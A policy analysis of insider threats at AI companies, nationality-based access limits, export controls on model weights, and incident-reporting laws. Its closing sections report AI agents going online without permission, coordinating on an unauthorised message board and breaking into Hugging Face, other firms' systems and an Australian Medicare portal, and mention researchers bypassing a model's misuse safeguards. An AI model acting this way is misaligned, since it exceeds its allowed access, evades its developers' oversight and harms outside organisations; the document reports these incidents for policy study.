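In question 2 the senators ask which insider weaknesses AI companies share. The clearest one in the public cases is that employees can move company files to personal accounts or devices. Ding did this at Google, and xAI alleges that Li did too. OpenAI accuses a former employee who returned to Apple of sending more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitching the device to Apple (Stanciuc, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, 2026). Apple denies the claims and says its own review found no evidence for them (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts*, 2026).

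Blocking personal storage on work computers would be a cheap first step. It would annoy staff who use one laptop for both work and personal tasks, and a determined thief could still photograph the screen.

Large companies have these problems too. In February 2026 prosecutors charged two former Google engineers and one engineer's husband, all Iranian citizens, with stealing secrets about the processor in Google's Pixel phones. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) lists conspiracy, theft and destroying evidence among the charges, but not economic espionage.

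Newer companies may be more exposed because they have had less time to build defences. John Carlin, a lawyer at Paul, Weiss, said in 2024 that smaller AI companies "just haven't thought about" insider threats, while Google and Microsoft had invested in counter-espionage for years. A year later, that was too sweeping even for xAI, which had a dedicated security team. But in Paul, Weiss' *New Crop of AI Startups More Vulnerable to Insider Threats*, Carlin also suggested that companies list the confidential data in their systems and get to know their regional FBI office before they need it, which is still sensible advice for a small firm.

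## May companies bar Chinese nationals from sensitive work, and should they?

An American AI company that bars Chinese nationals from sensitive work on its own initiative seriously risks breaking discrimination law. It may bar them when a law, regulation or government contract requires it, but as of December 2026 no published federal rule requires this for model weights. None of the nine companies appears to have published how many PRC nationals it employs or named a role it closes to them, so the senators' questions 5 and 6 have no public answer. Limits that apply to everyone in a role would probably prevent more theft than barring Chinese nationals, with fewer drawbacks, though they would leave some of the risk that worries the senators.

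### How many Chinese nationals work in American AI?

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of their researchers are Chinese nationals. The best studies count researchers by where they earned their first degree, because CVs list that but rarely state citizenship.

The newest large study is Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. It covers 10,280 researchers with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Nearly 60% had taken their first degree in China and 13% in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma. In 2025, 40.6% worked in China, up from 27.1% three years earlier, and 34.2% worked in the United States, down from 46.4%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

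These figures imply that at most about 54% of top researchers in the United States have a Chinese first degree. Of the authors with such a degree, 69% work in China, and the other 31%, at most about 19% of the whole sample, work elsewhere. The 54% figure assumes that everyone in this second group works in the United States. Some work in Europe or Singapore, so the true share is lower.

There is little data on individual companies. 凤凰网 cites an analysis by The Economist that found 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, and a leaked list showing that half the original members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. Meta received approval for around 6,300 H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, in 2025, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). But that number covers all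 nationalities and all kinds of jobs.

None of this answers question 5, which is about citizenship. The degree studies count a graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing as Chinese even if she has since become an American citizen, and a Chinese citizen who came to Berkeley at eighteen as American. Ancestry is the least useful measure of citizenship. When OpenAI demonstrated an image model on a livestream in April 2026, social media users guessed from the faces of the young Asian researchers around Sam Altman that at least half were of Chinese descent.

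People often mix these measures up. The figure they quote most is 38%, from the MacroPolo talent tracker, a project of the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* correctly reports that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Paulson Institute explains that it assigns "origin" by undergraduate degree. But in the America First Policy Institute's April brief, Yusuf Mahmood applies the 38% to American companies, although the tracker also covers universities, and infers that these researchers are "therefore likely Chinese nationals". Some surely are, but others have lived in America for twenty years and taken citizenship, and the tracker's data don't distinguish the two groups.

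Figures on nationality exist for students. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) shows that Chinese nationals' share of American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics has stayed between roughly 10% and 20% since 2000. But that share covers all of those fields, and many graduates later change their citizenship or leave the country.

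A company could answer question 5 fairly accurately for visa holders. An employer that sponsors someone's work visa knows that person's citizenship and must already state on the visa petition whether the job involves export-controlled technology. Records on permanent residents are less complete, because a green card shows its holder's country of birth but not their citizenship. For anyone not on a visa, the company would have to ask or guess.

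### What employment law allows

Two federal laws mainly determine whether companies may bar Chinese nationals from sensitive work. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire or fire. It protects American citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, but not people on work visas. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, roughly the country a person or their ancestors came from. It protects visa holders too, and it applies to hiring and to the terms of a job, which would include a decision to take someone off a project.

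A company that reserves a job for American citizens turns away green card holders and refugees, which immigration law forbids. If it excludes only PRC nationals, it still turns away the Chinese citizens in those protected groups, and singling out one country also invites a claim under Title VII.

The company could reply that its rule is based on citizenship, not national origin. The Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), where a Texas firm had refused to hire a Mexican citizen but employed many Americans of Mexican descent. But the court added that a citizenship rule is unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A rule that admits Britons and Indians but excludes Chinese citizens would be harder to defend than the Texas firm's, which applied to all noncitizens. Courts also disagree on whether an 1866 civil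 rights law forbids private employers to discriminate against noncitizens.

Both main laws have exceptions. One lets an employer discriminate by citizenship status where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The other, Title VII, lets an employer reject someone who doesn't meet a national security requirement set under a statute or executive order. A company with a classified contract can therefore reserve that work for people with clearances, who are nearly always American citizens, but a company can't use either exception just because it is worried about espionage.

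Export rules are the exception companies invoke most often, sometimes wrongly. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum by claiming that export law required it to. The suit relied on a rule in export law that treats those groups, and permanent residents, the same as citizens. The department dropped the case in 2025, but the rule still stands.

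### Deemed exports and model weights

If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If the technology would need a licence to go to China, the company also needs one before showing it to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in California.

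The senators' category of "PRC nationals" doesn't match the one in export law or the one in hiring law:

| Employee | Counted in question 5? | Foreign under the deemed-export rule? | Protected from citizenship-status discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Yes | No | Usually |
| Chinese citizen with asylum | Yes | No | Yes |
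| Canadian citizen born in China, on a work visa | No | Yes, as a Canadian | No |
| American citizen born in China | No | No | Yes |

Title VII protects all five from discrimination by national origin.

The deemed-export rule only matters for technology that needs a licence. Some chip designs need one, and model weights nearly did. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a new export classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of the most capable models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for another eighteen months, although many accounts treat it as dead from May. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's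 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed classification 4E091.

No standing export classification now covers model weights as such, so a company that wants to keep staff who are PRC nationals away from the weights can't cite one as its reason. The government can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June.

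### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending their systems. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give either model to any foreign national anywhere without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the ban covered its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

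The order came six weeks after the senators' letters but was not a response to them. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. A report by Amazon researchers seems to have prompted him. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. This concern is about what users could do with a model and has little to do with employees stealing it.

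Anthropic disputed the evidence. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre also examined the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, found them extraordinarily strong.

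The order was aimed at foreigners, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes a further difficulty for Anthropic's business customers: many had built the models into their own tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee might be using Fable 5 without logging in to it.

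Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Read literally, the two letters let a foreign engineer at Anthropic use the version with fewer safeguards but not the safer one sold to the public. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the Amazon technique and promised the government earlier access to future models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

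#### The legal dispute

Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to do this. Companies often receive private letters telling them that a particular export needs a licence, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. One regulation Lutnick relied on concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet he applied it to Canadians and Britons. He also relied on a power over emerging technologies that comes from a 2018 law and that Commerce had apparently never used before.

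It was also unclear whether using a model counts as an export at all, since the customer gets answers but never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. Commerce might have answered that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this argument weak, because the rules on deemed exports already exclude ordinary compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

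No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau responsible, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

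The objection about access is much weaker for the employees the senators asked about. An engineer who opens the weight files receives the technology itself, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts that this is probably a release. A narrower order covering only foreign staff with direct access to weights might well survive in court. It would also give companies a legal reason to exclude people, which they now lack.

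#### What it showed about sorting by nationality

Anthropic couldn't apply the order only to foreign customers because it didn't know who its customers were. Employees' nationality is easier to check, since an employer has their papers, but "foreign national" was still a poor proxy for "security risk". The export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign, so the order would have stopped a British engineer on a work visa but not a Chinese citizen with a green card. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called it "cartoonish" that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britons from using American models (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

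Lutnick restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff because he judged the safeguards adequate, and the wording Axios published makes no exception for Chinese citizens. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees "determined not to present a national security risk" (Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). Their question implies that someone will assess these employees individually rather than by citizenship.

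### The case for limits

Mahmood argues plainly that Chinese nationals pose a special risk. An AI company, he writes, is only as secure as its least trustworthy researcher. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, which in his view leaves Chinese researchers "little choice" if the Chinese government asks for their help. He cites Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer whom an American jury convicted in 2021 of a years-long campaign to steal aviation secrets through recruits inside aviation companies. He also notes reports that DeepSeek researchers have had to hand in their passports, as evidence that the Chinese state is willing to control people in this field. However, he describes the threat as coming from "unvetted" foreign nationals, which supports vetting them but not necessarily excluding them.

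Article 7 probably matters less than people think, because a Chinese court can't easily punish an engineer in San Francisco for ignoring it. The reported pressure on relatives and property is a better reason to worry about some employees, but it doesn't depend on Article 7 and can reach American citizens too. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, so someone who settles in America and naturalises stops being a Chinese citizen and no longer falls under Article 7, but she can still be pressured through parents who live in China.

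Still, citizenship is some evidence of risk, because a Chinese citizen is more likely than a Norwegian to have close family within reach of China's security services. The question is how much a company gains by acting on that.

### The case against, and the China Initiative

Opponents usually start with the China Initiative. The Justice Department launched it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft that benefited China, but prosecutors increasingly used it against academics who had not disclosed Chinese positions or funding on official forms. Several of those cases failed. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer and naturalised American, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, after a jury could not reach a verdict. When MIT Technology Review compiled the cases in 2021, it found that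 nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and only about a quarter had been convicted, though some of those not convicted were hackers in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had found no bias in the prosecutions, but that grouping them under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. Asian American organisations, including Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC and the Asian American Scholar Forum, had campaigned against the programme as racial profiling. In 2024 they opposed a bill to create a successor, which passed the House but never became law.

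Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them. That feeling doesn't prove profiling, but it affects whether people stay and whether they report something to the FBI.

A company that moves someone to another project does far less to them than a prosecutor who indicts them, so the China Initiative is more useful as a warning about how standards of evidence slip when an organisation starts with a country and then looks for suspects. A company might investigate an alert about a large upload much more closely if the engineer were Chinese than if they were American. It would then find more wrongdoing among its Chinese staff partly because it had looked harder there.

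#### Losing the researchers

The other main objection is that the United States would lose people it needs. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in America in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way. Most of those who came have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still in the country and ten had gone back to China.

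That is consistent with Ma and Yang's finding that China now keeps 69% of its graduates, up from 57% in 2022, because the two studies cover different people. Researchers who settled in America before 2019 have stayed, while more of the younger ones never leave China. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* attributes the change to both American policy and the rising quality of Chinese universities, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Ma wants Washington to repeal the order from Trump's first term that restricts visas for some Chinese graduate students.

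Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted in June that the order to Anthropic would send many Chinese-born researchers home. There is no clear public sign of that so far, perhaps because the order lasted only eighteen days. But a permanent bar on sensitive work would give ambitious researchers a good reason to leave, because they could never work on their company's best model. They would take their know-how with them, and if they joined a Chinese developer, the bar would have helped cause the kind of leak it was meant to prevent.

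The loss of researchers to China can be exaggerated. The Hoover Institution's study of 356 authors of DeepSeek's main papers found that more than half had never held a post outside China, so China can build strong models without luring anyone back. But most of the DeepSeek authors who had trained in the United States returned to China, which makes the loss harder to dismiss.

#### Other people steal too

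A ban on PRC nationals also does not address threats from people of other nationalities. Of the criminal cases involving AI and chip companies in 2026, one concerned a Saudi citizen and another concerned three Iranians. China recruits citizens of other countries too. In 2018 an American jury convicted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer from Virginia who had sold secrets to Chinese intelligence for $25,000. If Chinese intelligence knew that AI companies were screening out Chinese nationals, it would presumably look for more people like Mallory.

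### Would rules by role satisfy both sides?

A company can avoid many of the objections by restricting access by job and applying the same rules to everyone in that job, regardless of nationality. Nobody knows how much riskier Chinese nationals are than other employees, so it is unclear whether this would also address the senators' concern.

Suppose that 100 people can each copy a company's weights, and 15 of them are PRC nationals. Suppose also, generously to the case for a ban, that a PRC national is ten times as likely as anyone else to steal for a foreign government: one in 100, against one in 1,000. The expected number of thieves is then:

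| People who can copy the weights | Expected thieves |
|---|---|
| 100, including 15 PRC nationals | 0.235 |
| 100, with no PRC nationals | 0.100 |
| 40, including 6 PRC nationals | 0.094 |
| 40, with no PRC nationals | 0.040 |

If the assumption is right, a ban cuts the risk by more than half. But reducing the group to 40 people regardless of nationality cuts it slightly more. If no one can copy the weights without a colleague's approval, a thief also needs an accomplice. The chance that the mixed group of 40 contains two thieves is only about 0.4%, if they act independently.

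The last row shows that combining a ban with limited, shared access is safer still. This holds as long as PRC nationals carry any extra risk at all, so arithmetic alone can't rule out a ban. But once access is limited and shared, a ban removes only a small remaining risk, while the company still faces as many lawsuits and loses as many researchers. The assumption of independence could also fail, since an intelligence service might pressure two colleagues at once. For the most dangerous models, a government might reasonably decide that even the small remaining risk is too much. It should then write a ban into law or a contract, with a way for individuals to be cleared, rather than leave companies to improvise a rule that a court may strike down.

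Rules based on role do not help an engineer whose parents get a visit from the police, and any serious answer to the senators has to address her situation. A company could give everyone in a sensitive job a confidential way to report an approach or a threat, and promise that nobody will lose their post for using it. Employees would find that promise hard to believe if the company already excluded people for being Chinese. Someone who reported that Beijing was pressuring her family would be confirming the company's suspicion, so she would have good reason to keep quiet.

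## When must a company report a theft, or a model that acts on its own?

An American AI company that discovers its model weights were stolen usually has no legal duty to tell an American authority unless the theft has led to someone's death or injury. The AI incident reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois all include that condition. European rules come closer to covering the theft itself. The state laws are almost as narrow about models that act on their own, the subject of the senators' question 8. California officials decided that their state's law did not cover the best-known case of 2026.

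### What the state laws count as an incident

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws cover unreleased models too.

The copy of the Californian statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the other two states use almost the same words:

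- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

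Theft of weights therefore doesn't count by itself. It also doesn't meet the laws' definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model itself has to do something in the incident, such as help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escape its developer's control. A spy copying the weights doesn't meet that requirement, even though property includes intangible property and a leading model's weights could be worth more than $1 billion.

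A company might have to report a model that sent its own weights to a stranger's server, if a court agreed that it can lose property while keeping a copy. A fall in the company's share price wouldn't count as damage to property, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Lawmakers chose this narrow definition after considering broader ones. The original RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's site, covered theft or "escape" of weights whenever the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment added the injury test. California lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according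 to an analysis for the state legislature.

California also nearly enacted a stricter law in 2024, a year before SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, which would have given companies 72 hours to report a theft of weights that increased the risk of critical harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks the state made a mistake.

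All three laws make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders, but they don't have to tell the state if someone steals the weights.

### Who hears, and how fast

When an incident qualifies, the laws differ mainly in the deadline and the office that receives the report. The New York column follows the amended act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

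| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after deciding that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it |
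| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

The fines for failing to report an incident apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers, which could include Thinking Machines Lab or Safe Superintelligence, would still have to report one if they had trained a large enough model.

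Read literally, the 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. If a company learned that a thief was about to use its stolen model to attack a hospital, the rule wouldn't strictly apply until someone was hurt, though any sensible company would call the police anyway.

None of the three laws requires a company to notify the US government, which is what the senators asked about. State officials may forward reports to the federal government but don't have to. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides a confidential channel for them. The state laws are broader than question 7 in one respect, because they apply no matter who the thief was.

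New York could still close part of the gap, because its new office may consider additional reporting requirements. Those might cover thefts that haven't injured anyone, though a company could object that lawmakers left such thefts out on purpose.

### European and federal rules

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm but covers more kinds, including serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

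In July 2025 the Commission published a more specific, voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. Under the code, the exfiltration of model weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, and a company has five days to send a first report. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this deadline, and Meta refused to sign.

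The United States has no general federal law that makes a company report the theft of its own trade secrets. Three narrower federal rules might apply:

- **Securities law.** A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted this rule in 2023. The company can't put off the decision unreasonably, but the US Attorney General can delay publication to protect national security. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are all publicly traded.
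- **Critical infrastructure.** Under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA, companies in critical sectors must report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for that rule and postponed it to 2026. Its 2024 draft covered most larger companies in sectors such as information technology, which would probably include the big AI developers.
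- **Defence contracts.** Many military contractors must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours if an incident affects protected defence information on their systems. A commercial model's weights wouldn't normally be such information.

### One theft under every rule

Suppose a company finds at 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027 that a foreign hacker has copied the weights of an unreleased model. Nobody has been hurt, and the hacker took nothing else. All three state laws will be in force by then.

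| Rule | Does the theft count? | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Nobody | None (26 January if the theft had injured someone) |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Nobody | None (Thursday 9 a.m. if it had) |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Nobody | None (Thursday 9 a.m. if it had) |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful | The AI Office, if the act applies | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for a company that signed it, if the code reaches unreleased models | The AI Office | Saturday 16 January |
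| SEC rule | Only if the company has public shares and the theft is material | Investors, through a public filing | Friday 15 January, if the company decides on Monday that it is material |
| CIRCIA | Probably, if the final rule is in force and covers the company | CISA | Thursday 9 a.m. |
| Defence contracts | Only if protected defence information was affected | The Pentagon | Thursday 9 a.m. |

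A privately owned company that holds no defence information and falls outside CIRCIA would have no duty to tell anyone in the United States. If it had signed the European code, it might have to tell EU regulators by Saturday. But it could argue that the AI Act doesn't cover an unreleased model, because the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market.

A large public company might also stay silent about a theft. The SEC rule depends on what investors would care about, and a company the size of Microsoft or Alphabet could argue that the theft of one experimental model wouldn't change its finances much. The model's weights might still be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

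Suppose that in March someone uses the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The January theft has resulted in a death, so the state deadlines begin once the company learns enough to connect the two. But it might never learn, because it can't see what the thief does with the copy. The government could therefore hear about the theft only after the damage, if at all.

A company can call the FBI right away even if no law requires it to. Google did so within about a week of understanding what Ding had taken.

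### Three cases of models acting on their own

Question 8 concerns models that act against their operator's intent. Within four months of the letters, three sets of incidents had made it much less hypothetical. None was reported as a theft of weights or a message to China.

#### Hugging Face

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's security staff saw unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

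OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly once it understood what had happened, but it was much slower to detect it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and going online without permission, but didn't understand what this meant. OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests in July, and the agents soon set up the board again. About 1,200 agents found it and 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reported.

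OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face was already containing the breach when OpenAI's staff got in touch. OpenAI later found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and promised to notify the owners directly. It is not publicly clear when the US government learned of the attack. Forlini could not establish whether or when Hugging Face had told the FBI, and the FBI declined to comment.

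#### Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had inadvertently entered systems at three outside organisations. The August letter from the Office of Senator Jim Banks notes that one of the three models was an internal research model. The letter gives no dates for the intrusions or for when Anthropic discovered them, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic disclosed its incidents faster than OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar escape at about the same time.

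#### The Australian Medicare portal

The slowest notice came in Australia. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

Documents that the government tabled in parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after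 OpenAI sent the email.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds and records the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office hears | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI to* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long". He had a good case about the 29 days when OpenAI knew of the breach and the agency didn't. But more than half the delay came before OpenAI had found anything, and the government was largely responsible for the last nine days.

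### Would the new laws have helped?

Jonathan Snow, the Californian official responsible for homeland security, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been physically injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion.

The legal answer may be less settled than Snow made it sound. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, calls it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered any of the three state laws. The best argument that it did relies on the fourth kind of incident, where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. OpenAI's agents had gone online without permission and communicated where they weren't supposed to. This happened during a test, but the test measured hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception might not apply. Someone would still have to show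 that the agents had deceived OpenAI, rather than escaped its notice, and that this materially increased a catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgement first, and it has little reason to conclude that it must report.

A clear duty to report might not have changed much in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day, well before California's 15-day limit would have expired on 4 August. A 72-hour limit would have made a bigger difference in the Medicare case. If counted from 12 August, it would have required notice almost four weeks earlier. But the rule would have to cover intrusions that cause no injury and require the company to tell the system's owner, which none of the state laws does.

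OpenAI itself has asked California to expand its AI safety law (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). US senators have since sought records from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging*, 2026). The Medicare breach has also strengthened the Australian government's plans for an AI safety law in 2027.

### What companies say they will do

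Companies' published promises to notify a government mostly cover events other than those the senators asked about, or leave the company free to decide.

In its 2025 scaling policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body when a model needed protections stronger than its ASL-2 standard. Officials would learn from this notice that a powerful model existed, but not whether anyone had stolen it. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A stolen model might qualify, but the framework set no deadline.

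xAI came closer to question 8 in its 2025 framework. It listed immediate notice to law enforcement among the steps it might take against an imminent threat of serious harm, including loss of control of a model. This would cover an emergency, but not necessarily a quiet theft discovered weeks later.

In June 2025, OpenAI published a policy for reporting security flaws it finds in other people's software. The policy deliberately leaves the timing open to give the software's maker time to fix the flaw. OpenAI seems to have handled the Medicare breach similarly. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to the address for outside tips, although OpenAI's own agent had already used the flaw to get in. An agency receiving hundreds of such tips could easily miss the difference between a flaw and a breach. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI listed five steps it was taking, including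 helping the victim and reporting a flaw to a software supplier. The list did not include notifying a government, though OpenAI may have done so privately.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. But a company can meet that requirement with a policy that covers only incidents that fit the law's definition, which excludes the theft the senators asked about in question 7. To give the senators a useful answer, a company would name the agency it would call, who in the company decides whether to call, and a time limit that applies even when nobody has been hurt.

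### Should fast notice be compulsory?

The basic case for a legal duty to report is that companies know much more about their models than governments do and may prefer to keep embarrassing incidents quiet. LawAI argues that reports would give governments more of that information and help settle disputes about a fast-changing technology. OpenAI's 2023 breach, for example, became public only when the press reported it a year later.

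Reporting stolen weights quickly matters because the government can do things a company can't. The FBI can seize computers and stop a suspect at an airport. Intelligence agencies can look for signs that a foreign service has the model, and CISA can warn other developers that the same hackers may be inside their networks. Stolen weights go out of date quickly, so a report made after 15 days could come too late for much of the period when the model was most dangerous.

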